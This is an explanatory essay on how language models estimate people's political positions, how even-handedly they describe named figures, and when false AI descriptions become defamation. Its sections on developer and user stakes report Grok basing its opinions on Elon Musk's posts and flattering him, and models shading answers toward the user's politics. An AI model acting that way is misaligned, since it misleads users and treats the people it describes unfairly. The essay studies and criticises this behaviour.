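Political scientists usually place politicians by their votes. DW-NOMINATE, a standard scale for the US Congress, puts members who vote alike close together. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) instead used what a language model had learned about US senators. They had ChatGPT compare all 5,151 possible pairs of 102 senators on a liberal-conservative scale, then converted its answers into scores.

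Asking a model for a score directly is simpler, but different models use the same numbers differently. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on a 1-to-9 scale didn't match between models. A paired comparison avoids the problem because the model only has to choose one of two names.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each person a score θ, and the probability that the language model picks person i over person j is:

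P(i over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Suppose a model compares our four thinkers on how firmly they reject machine consciousness, and Okoro scores 2.0 and Brandt 0.9. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.9 is about 2.46, the probability that the model picks Okoro over Brandt is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.46), or 75%. Researchers work backward from the model's choices to find the scores that make those choices most likely. If the model picked Okoro in three of four comparisons with Brandt, and there were no other data, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be about 1.1, as it is here.

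Only the gap between scores affects the probability. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would also give 75%, so no particular score means "moderate". Researchers often make the scores add up to zero, which puts the centre at the group's average. If they added ten people who agreed with Okoro, Brandt's score would fall even though her views hadn't changed.

Wu and colleagues' scores had an overall correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and only 0.649 among Republicans, for whom one set of scores accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from telling Democrats from Republicans, which anyone could do with a list of members' parties.

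### Newer models and people who don't vote

Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, applied the method to European parties. They gave GPT-3.5 only the parties' names and countries and asked which of two was more right-wing. The resulting scores matched experts' placements best, voters' placements less well, and the parties' own manifestos worst. They conclude that the scores capture a party's reputation more than its policies. Voters and experts may also go by reputation, but a user who asks where Brandt stands usually wants to know what she has said, and her reputation may come from people who haven't read her. The scores also did not accurately track changes in parties' positions.

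In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test with newer models on 347,801 pairs. The average correlation with experts was 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.772 for GPT-3.5. But the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, also a current model, scored only 0.755. The experts' placements were public before the new models were trained, so part of the agreement may come from memorization.

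GPT-6 Luna also put the probability that the first party was more right-wing below 1% or above 99% in 74% of the comparisons. Qwen3.8-27B was that certain in only 16%. Many pairs of parties must be fairly close together, so a model's confidence that one person is to the right of another is weak evidence of how far apart they are.

Other researchers have placed people and organisations without voting records:

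- **US federal agencies.** *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used paired comparisons and got scores that correlated strongly with an expert survey. The prompt asked which agency "is perceived to be more liberal", so it openly asked for reputation.
- **Congressional candidates.** *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) brings together measures from votes, donations and campaign websites. A candidate who has never held office can have a website but no votes, so two candidates' positions may come from very different evidence.
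- **Middle Eastern parties.** For *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), Gara had nine models score 80 parties, many of them in places where parties publish no manifesto. The models agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.86 out of 1.

Gara warns that models trained on overlapping text can agree because they share a mistake. In a small pilot, the parties' placements changed more when the same model scored them again from cited documents than when a different model scored them. That is a good reason to give a model the documents before asking it to compare people. None of these projects tested placements of scholars, and Gara has not yet scored individual politicians.

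Models seem to be better at ordering people than at placing each one on a scale. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven models on how much the manifestos of eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always choosing the lowest level. They mostly overestimated the emphasis, calling an issue a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases when the correct figure was 34%.

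When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 96%. The models didn't have to find or interpret a manifesto, so this shows only that they could use the scale once they had the answer. The test also measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not their stance on it. Still, the result suggests that "Okoro rules out more than Ibarra does" is safer than "Okoro is an extreme sceptic".

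### The pull towards the typical member

Models also tend to put political parties too far apart. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on ten policy scales, such as government against private health insurance. They compared the answers with where party members had placed themselves in the American National Election Studies. Their measure of exaggeration is γ in this formula:

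predicted position = members' average + γ × (members' average − other party's average)

If γ is zero, the prediction matches the members' average. A positive γ means the model moved the party away from its rival. γ averaged 0.89 for GPT-4 and ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. It averaged 0.44 for people who answered the same question about the parties. Suppose Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3.5. The prediction for Republicans would be about 5.4 with GPT-4's average γ and about 4.9 with people's.

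Some of this may not be exaggeration. The models placed the party, while members placed themselves, and a party's leaders and platform can be further from the centre than its supporters. The survey file also covers several decades, so a model that described today's parties would differ from the average without exaggerating. The comparison with people's guesses is fairer, since those people and the models answered the same question. But the models are old, and the study covered only two American parties.

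Jeoung and colleagues explain the pattern with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a group by its most distinctive trait even when few members have it. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but people overestimate that share because it is much higher than the worldwide figure of under 2%.

The same shortcut could distort a description of one person. Suppose 30% of sceptics about AI consciousness think no machine can ever be conscious, and hardly anyone else does. The view is distinctive of sceptics, though most don't hold it. A model that has classed Brandt as a sceptic might attribute the view to her and so place her next to Okoro. Jeoung and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit the earlier finding that models have trouble representing people whose views are unusual for their camp.

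A Swiss study shows how easily good overall results can hide such errors. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) had models predict ideology scores calculated from the votes of 225 members of parliament. GPT-5's average error was 0.75, and its ranking of the members had a correlation of 0.94 with the real one. Giving every member their party's average score reduced the error to 0.30 and raised the correlation to 0.97. The party averages had an unfair advantage, because they came from the same votes as the scores being predicted. But this method gives all members of a party the same score, so a correlation of 0.94 is not evidence that GPT-5 could distinguish between members of the same party. Yuan and colleagues' own system, which gave a model extra parliamentary information, still handled differences among Social Democrats poorly.

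Prompting may help a little. When Jeoung and colleagues asked the models for reasons, warned them about the shortcut or had them revise their answers, the index of stereotyping for GPT-4 fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for members' real answers. Llama 3 8B, however, got worse with the warning. A better defence against stereotyping a named person is to compare the model's description with what that person wrote.

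### Labels, reasons and unequal records

People often reject the labels that others give them. Critics might call Okoro a "machine denier", for example, and he might object that the phrase makes a philosophical argument sound like a refusal to face facts. Whether a label fits can depend more on its definition than on what the subject has done. In Gara's study, one model gave the Israeli party Likud +4 on a liberal-democracy scale from −10 to +10, apparently because the party takes part in elections. The same model gave Likud −3 when the definition also covered conduct in power.

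Even "left" and "right" are not neutral terms. Warode (2026), in *How do elites view ideology?*, studied what candidates for the German parliament associated with the two words and found asymmetrical attitudes to them. A candidate may therefore accept every policy a label refers to but still object to the label because of its connotations.

But people shouldn't have a veto over how they are labeled, or a politician who wanted to end all immigration could insist on being called "moderate". The model can usually leave out the label and report the position: "Okoro argues that no machine can ever be conscious." If the user asks whether Okoro is a "machine denier", the model has to discuss the phrase. It should explain who uses it, what they mean by it, and what Okoro's objection is.

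A single axis is misleading when a view has several parts. Wu and colleagues' method put Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, at the liberal end of the Senate overall, but near the middle of the Democratic caucus on gun control. The overall score would mislead a user who cares about guns. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an average position near the centre can also conceal a set of strongly partisan views.

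Even a single axis can have two meanings. Gara's models scored parties on whether they were for or against the regime. For Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that overthrew the Assad government and then took power, five models gave −9 or −10 and four gave +7 or +8. They agreed on the facts, but some scored the group against the old regime and others against the new one. An average would have put the group near the middle, which is wrong on either reading.

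Single-axis summaries can still be useful. Someone who wants a quick picture of the US Senate will learn a lot from a left-right scale, because senators' views on different issues tend to go together. But nobody has shown that Brandt's views on present systems, future systems and legal rights go together in the same way.

People can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Suppose Okoro opposes legal rights for AI because he thinks machines can't be conscious, and Falk opposes them because she thinks companies would use their systems' rights to escape liability. A model could truthfully list both as opponents, but "Falk agrees with Okoro about AI rights" would mislead anyone who took it to mean she also thinks machines can't be conscious.

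Scales that use only votes make this mistake systematically. If a left-wing member of Congress votes against her party's bill because it does too little, the scale counts her vote the same way as a conservative's vote against it. Wu and colleagues note that DW-NOMINATE shifts such rebels towards the centre. It has rated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats as moderates, an oddity that J. B. Lewis discusses in a Voteview article cited in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*. When a model places people by their conclusions, it should add each person's main reason if the reasons differ.

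The amount of space each side gets also affects what readers infer. Suppose 40 philosophers have published on whether current AI systems are conscious, and only Falk thinks that some are. An answer with one paragraph on Falk and another on Okoro, one of the other 39, suggests that the field is evenly divided. Equal space is fine if the user asked about those two, or if Falk's argument takes longer to explain, but the model should then add that it found nobody else among the 40 who have published who shares her view. It shouldn't generalize this to all philosophers, since those who find the idea absurd may not have written about it.

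The last difficulty is comparing two people when one has a sparse record. Okoro has written three books, so a model can describe his views on animals, brain implants and robots. Ibarra has given one lecture. If she didn't mention animals, the model shouldn't treat her as neutral about them. Gara likewise leaves a score blank when a question doesn't apply to a party, because a zero would put the party in the middle of a debate it isn't part of. The model should compare Okoro and Ibarra only on questions both have addressed, and shouldn't fill the gaps with what people like Ibarra usually think.

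### A procedure for writing a placement

1. Identify the question. If the user's wording covers several, answer them separately.
2. Find what each person has said about it, with the date, and preferably in their own words.
3. Check that the statements are about the same thing. If someone has said nothing relevant, say so and leave them out of the comparison.
4. Describe the difference in plain words, including the reasons if people reach the same conclusion by different routes.
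5. Add a label such as "moderate" only if the sentence also makes clear what it means and who the person is being compared with.

Suppose a user asks, "Is Ada Brandt closer to Peter Okoro or Marta Ibarra on AI consciousness?" The question covers both present and future systems, so the model should first separate the two. All three people have commented on both. Their statements on present systems are about different years, so the model can report that each person said the systems of the time were not conscious, but not that the three agree about today's systems.

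On future systems, Okoro says never and Ibarra says probably. Brandt's "less sure" rules out Okoro's certainty, but she could think conscious machines are 5% likely or 60% likely. The model therefore can't tell which of the two she is closer to. A good answer would be:

"All three have said that the AI systems of their time weren't conscious, Brandt in 2018 and the others more recently. They differ about future systems. Okoro says no machine can ever be conscious, while Ibarra, in the one lecture I found, said some probably will be. Brandt said in 2025 that she was 'less sure about the systems still to come'. Her statement is less definite than either of theirs, and I found nothing that shows whose view she is closer to."

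The user wanted one name and didn't get it. Calling Brandt "a moderate sceptic, closer to Okoro" would seem more helpful, but the model would have to make up how likely she thinks conscious machines are.

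## Do models treat the people they describe even-handedly?

Models are not consistently even-handed. They describe the same political figures more or less favourably depending on which company built the model and which language the user writes in. It is harder to say which of those descriptions are unfair, because two people with equally long records can deserve very different descriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic report good results on their own tests of political balance, but those tests mostly compare positions on issues, so they are weak evidence of how a model would describe two rival senators.

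### How 19 models described 3,991 people

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people. They started from Pantheon, a database of famous people based on Wikipedia, and kept those born after 1850 who lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages. More than half were politicians or military figures. Some are long dead, and all are far better known than Ada Brandt.

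The test had three steps:

1. The researchers asked a model, for example, "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They gave no hint that they were interested in its attitude to him.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, told it that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose from five options, from "very negative" to "very positive".
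3. They converted these ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them over everyone with the same tag. The 61 tags covered attitudes such as support for the European Union. GPT-4 had assigned them from each person's English Wikipedia summary.

The researchers did this in each of the six languages that a model supported, and filtered out descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. The indirect method helped avoid refusals, which were common in trial runs when they asked models to evaluate someone morally.

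The language of the question clearly affected the ratings. In Chinese, models were relatively favourable to supporters of China and hard on its critics. In Russian, they were relatively favourable to figures who supported Russia or criticised the West. These results are relative because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average for each tag and each language, so a group could be rated relatively favourably in Russian and still get mostly negative ratings.

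The models differed most when each answered in the main language of its home country. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and environmental protection, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the details may not hold for current ones.

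### Whose ideology is it?

The study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could add up because so many people use these models. The study is good evidence that descriptions differ, but it supports the stronger claim in its title less well.

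The politics of a model's creators can't explain why the same model gave different ratings in different languages, but differences between Chinese and English training text might. Comparisons between regions also mix the two causes, because several Chinese models answered only in Chinese and English, while GPT-4o answered in all six languages. The Arab results come from only two fairly small models.

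The comparison among American models avoids the language problem, but it produced an odd grouping. Buyl and colleagues found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were ideologically similar to xAI's, while Meta's were closer to Google's. If a model's ideology reflects its company's politics, then Anthropic's politics in 2024 were closer to those of Elon Musk's company than to Google's, which is possible but not the usual view of these companies. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, since most developers publish too little about how they build their models.

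Each model also graded its own descriptions, so the ratings reflect both how a model describes people and how it grades descriptions. If two models both write that a politician "led the 2019 protests in Hong Kong", but one rates the sentence positive and the other negative, the study records a difference even though a user would have read the same words. A single outside grader would have avoided this problem, though it would have had its own biases.

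### Testing a model with paired prompts

A tester can look for uneven treatment more directly by making the same request about two opposed figures and comparing the answers. For example, Peter Okoro and Ingrid Falk are on opposite sides of the debate about machine consciousness. The tester could ask for a short summary of each one's view and how others have received it.

| Person | Answer |
|---|---|
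| Peter Okoro | Okoro insists that no machine can ever be conscious, a claim that many researchers reject. |
| Ingrid Falk | Falk, who has written a dozen articles on the subject, argues that some AI systems are probably conscious. Some colleagues disagree. |

Both answers could be accurate, but the model describes Falk more carefully than Okoro. It writes that Falk "argues" but Okoro "insists", mentions Falk's dozen articles but not Okoro's three books, and makes the opposition to Okoro sound stronger. A fairer answer about Okoro would begin, "Okoro, who has written three books on the subject, argues that no machine can ever be conscious."

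One such pair proves little, because the answers might differ on another day and Okoro may really have more critics than Falk. A tester therefore needs many pairs to check whether the harsher answers consistently go to the same side. The tester also has to check both answers against the record, since a model that misrepresented Okoro and Falk equally badly would look even-handed.

Another way to rule out real differences between people is to keep the text fixed and change only the name. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a test that replaced politicians' names. The models' preferences varied with model size and language, and changing the names significantly reduced the bias. This suggests that the models were reacting partly to who the politician was. The same test would work for Okoro. If a model summarised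 one of his articles less favourably under his name than under Falk's, the article couldn't explain the difference.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one defending Republican healthcare policy. The company measured three things:

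- **Even-handedness** is the share of pairs in which both answers are about equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives** is the share of answers that acknowledge counterarguments.
- **Refusals** is the share of answers in which the model declines to help.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in pairs. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test's technical documentation, the grader could rate the first answer as better, the second as better, or the two as similar. A pair passed if the grader gave "similar" a probability above 50%.

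Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The top four were too close to rank. The comparison slightly favored Claude because its usual system prompt (instructions a model receives before each conversation) included a request to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest in using its own model, Claude, to grade its rivals' models. It checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgments. This figure overstates how well the graders' judgments match, because both passed most pairs and so would often have agreed by chance. The documentation reports a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.55. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement.

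The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only noted that the issue was complex, or when one side got better arguments than the other. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Claude's stricter standard is better for descriptions of people, since a vague paragraph about Okoro and a detailed one about Falk don't treat the two even-handedly.

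The headline score also doesn't show the direction of any bias. A score of 95% means about 68 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, and it would be the same whether those 68 were split between left and right or all favoured one side.

Anthropic has kept using the test. In April, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and named three outside organisations that were helping with a broader review. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with describing a person accurately.

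The test covers issues such as abortion, education policy and police reform, so it is about political positions and hardly at all about named people. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, but a model could pass by describing conservative views in general and still be unfair to a particular conservative senator.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. The GPT-5 thinking model scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason.

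The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to neutral and slightly slanted questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses were about nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes or code. If 1% were political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased under this estimate, which is still low but a hundred times the published figure.

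Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and is mainly trying to stop certain behaviours. The objection is fair, although a list of behaviours is easier to test than a definition. The bigger gap is that only one of those behaviours, uneven coverage, bears directly on how ChatGPT describes people. OpenAI's sample questions concern policies and broad groups, such as conservatives or young mothers. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so it did not measure which articles about a person ChatGPT selects.

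OpenAI has published less since the 2025 evaluation. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to that evaluation but gives no new scores.

An outside test by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, found much worse results. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% isn't a rate of bias, because a balanced answer with a poor source would also fail, but a model that scores well for balance can still get a lot wrong.

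### When the developer has a stake

A developer has a stake in how its model describes some people, including its owner, its critics and the heads of rival companies. The clearest public case is xAI's Grok. Days after Grok 4's release in July 2025, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (The Star, 2025) reported that the model sometimes looked up Musk's position before giving an opinion.

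In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's views on the first attempt. Willison asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context", and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

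Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide for its answers because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI also promised to fix the underlying model.

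If a user asks what Musk thinks about Gaza, an assistant should read his posts. Grok's mistake was to base its own opinions on them. The same habit could affect its descriptions of other people, for example by making a critic of Musk sound less reasonable, but these reports don't show that this happened.

A model can fail to be even-handed by flattering its owner. In November 2025, Grok praised Elon Musk extravagantly in replies on X, in one case placing him above the basketball player LeBron James for overall fitness. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to provoke such answers. Even if that was the cause, it would be useful to ask the same questions about other company heads and check whether Grok's praise was equally silly.

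### When the user has a side

Developers train models partly on what users like, and users often like answers that agree with them. This can lead a model to adjust its account of someone to suit whoever is asking. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study in which all 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's political leaning. OpenAI's results for charged questions are consistent with this finding.

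Both are evidence about political answers in general. A direct test would be to ask a model about one person many times, changing only what the user reveals about their own politics. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect some slant in how models describe people, but there is no good estimate of how much.

A model can shade its account of someone's views using only true statements. Suppose two users ask where Ada Brandt stands on AI consciousness. The first mentions campaigning for AI rights, and the model replies that Brandt said in 2025 she was "less sure about the systems still to come". The second calls AI consciousness a fad, and the model replies that Brandt argued in 2018 that no existing AI system was conscious. Both replies are true, but each user leaves thinking that Brandt is on their side.

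A model can reasonably adapt the vocabulary or length of its answer to the user, and a specialist may want more detail about Brandt's argument. Under OpenAI's standard, a model may mirror the user's tone but not change its reasoning, coverage or facts, so it should tell both users about the article and the interview.

### Fairness is not equal praise

An accurate description can sound hostile simply because most readers dislike the view. Suppose a newspaper columnist has argued that only landowners should be allowed to vote. If a model reports this plainly, most readers will think badly of the columnist. If it says the columnist "favours a more traditional electorate", the description sounds as pleasant as one of a rival who wants to lower the voting age. But it hides what the columnist believes, and the columnist might object to it too.

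Average favourability is a limited measure of even-handedness. Some people in Buyl and colleagues' study were tagged as involved in corruption, and describing them as warmly as everyone else wouldn't make a model fairer. Likewise, if one party's politicians had made more statements that the public finds offensive, an accurate model would produce more unflattering descriptions of that party.

A model can be biased even if every sentence it writes is true. OpenAI makes this point about one-sided framing and selective evidence, and the answers about Okoro and Falk show how little is needed to bias a description. Models can also credit people unevenly. For example, Berman and colleagues found that models left out some groups' names more often than others'.

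A model should take equal care with each person it describes. When it compares two people, it should describe each one's views in terms that person would recognise, include both people's reasons if it includes either's, and apply the same standard to criticism of each. If a user asks about the tax plans of two politicians who both have old drink-driving convictions, the model should usually omit the convictions, because the user asked about taxes. If it mentions one, it should mention the other.

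De Bie goes further and says that neutrality "cannot even be defined", since a model always has to choose what to emphasise. That is a good reason to distrust any company that calls its model unbiased, but some choices are still better than others. Two people who disagree about whether Okoro is right can still agree that it is unfair to write that he "insists" while Falk "argues". They may never agree on which objection to his view is most important, but the model can at least say who makes the objection it includes, so that readers can judge the critic as well as Okoro.

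## When does a false description become defamation?

Under US law, a false description of someone is defamation only if it states or implies a fact, would damage the person's reputation, reaches at least one other person, and results from fault by whoever published it. Most false accounts of people's views don't qualify, because holding the view wouldn't damage the person's reputation. When an account is damaging enough, fault is usually the hardest requirement to establish, because it depends on what the publisher knew or should have known. This test is difficult to apply to a language model's output, which no person wrote or read before the user did.

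### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation law varies from state to state, but the basic elements are much the same, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. Suppose an assistant tells a conference organiser that Ada Brandt once defended racist hiring, and she never did. This is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, and it is defamatory because it would make people think worse of her. The claim must also be "published", which only means that someone other than Brandt received it, so a private chat can count. She would also have to show harm, though Delaware presumes it for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee requires evidence of harm, such as humiliation or emotional distress.

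The fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether she is a public figure. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, a standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It has nothing to do with spite, despite the name. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

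People can be public figures on one subject and private on others. Brandt probably isn't a public figure even on AI consciousness. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a scientist hadn't become a public figure by publishing in professional journals and receiving public research grants. Little-known scholars may therefore have the easier standard to meet, and models often have too little information about them.

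### Altered quotes, opinions and repeated claims

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", among other things he denied saying. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words amounts to a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. The Court didn't want to penalize journalists for every edit that tidied up a speaker's grammar. But it also rejected the lower court's rule, which protected any altered quote that was a "rational interpretation" of what the person had said, because readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's own words. Malcolm won before a jury in 1994.

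The Court described two ways an invented quote can injure someone. It can contain a false fact, as when a writer has an official confess to a crime. Even without a false fact, it can suggest a bad trait or an attitude the speaker doesn't have. The second kind is the relevant one when a model misstates what someone thinks.

Many of the misquotations that journalists found in chatbots' answers would not meet the *Masson* test. When Perplexity changed Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", the meaning stayed the same. The invented quote attributed to Lisa Feldman Barrett in Steven Rosenbaum's book did change the meaning, since she doesn't think emotions are reactions at all. But a material change isn't enough, because the new meaning also has to be defamatory, and plenty of respected psychologists do think emotions are reactions.

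A false claim can be defamatory even when it is phrased as an opinion. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned a newspaper column implying that a high-school wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinions. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied, and that this can do as much damage as saying "Jones is a liar."

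The Court contrasted this with the opinion that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin", which it said would not support a claim. Nobody can prove or disprove that kind of ignorance. But the sentence also implies that the mayor accepts those teachings. If he doesn't, that part misstates his views, and "in my opinion" doesn't protect it. For the same reason, a model can't make a false claim about Brandt safe by adding "arguably".

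Naming the source of a false claim doesn't necessarily prevent liability. Under the repetition rule, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it. "According to one blogger, Brandt defended racist hiring" can therefore be defamatory even though the blogger did write that. The main exception is for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, such as trials, and some courts also protect neutral reports of newsworthy accusations. An assistant is at much less risk if it tells the user that it found the claim only in a critic's post that doesn't quote Brandt, and not in Brandt's own work, because the user then has reason to doubt the claim.

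Section 230, a federal law from 1996, gives search engines a further defence for other people's content. Under it, an online service is not the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. As *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains, Google isn't liable when its results link to a libellous blog post, although the blogger may be. AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, are different because Google's own model composes them. In *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take the view that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

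The argument is strongest if the cited pages don't contain the claim. A Minnesota business, Wolf River Electric, sued Google after an AI Overview said that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint alleges that none of the linked sites reported such a lawsuit. If so, it is hard to see who other than Google could have provided the information.

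### When a false view damages a reputation

A statement about what someone thinks is a statement of fact, because the person either holds the view or doesn't. Whether a false one is defamatory depends on how people would regard someone who held that view. If an assistant wrongly said that Brandt opposes legal rights for AI, the claim would be false but not defamatory, even if it lost her an invitation, because respectable people disagree about AI rights.

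The table gives a likely answer for several false sentences about her. A court would also consider the context and the audience.

| False sentence | Likely to be defamatory? |
|---|---|
| Brandt opposes legal rights for AI. | No. Holding either view is respectable. |
| Brandt wrote, "Machines will never be conscious." | No. The quote changes her meaning, but many respected philosophers could have written it. |
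| Brandt said that people who believe in AI consciousness are mentally ill. | Possibly. It suggests a contempt for colleagues that could damage her professionally. |
| Brandt argued that employers should reject applicants because of their race. | Yes. It is a specific claim about a view that most people find disgraceful. |
| I suspect that an AI company paid Brandt to deny that its systems are conscious. | Probably. It is phrased as a suspicion but implies a corrupt payment. |

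False claims about someone's politics have helped plaintiffs win defamation suits. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the case that led to the negligence standard for private people, a magazine had falsely called the lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter". Gertz eventually won $400,000, though the magazine had also implied that he had a criminal record. Whether a political label is defamatory depends partly on the period, since "Leninist" did more damage to an American lawyer in 1969, when the article appeared, than it might now.

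Courts have been more tolerant of loose political labels. In *Buckley v. Littell* (1976), a federal appeals court held that linking the conservative writer William F. Buckley to fascism was too imprecise to count as a statement of fact. A model that calls Brandt an "extremist" may therefore carry less legal risk than one that attributes a specific, checkable position to her. But the specific claim serves readers better because they can verify it.

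Defamation law also doesn't protect Brandt if a model presents her argument without her name. She may resent this suppression, but the output contains no false statement about her.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link he gave it. After further questions, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the real complaint didn't mention Walters. Riehl found this out within about 90 minutes and never published the claim.

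Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called the information "obviously erroneous", an argument that helps the defence in a defamation case. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone's *AI one year on* (2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling.

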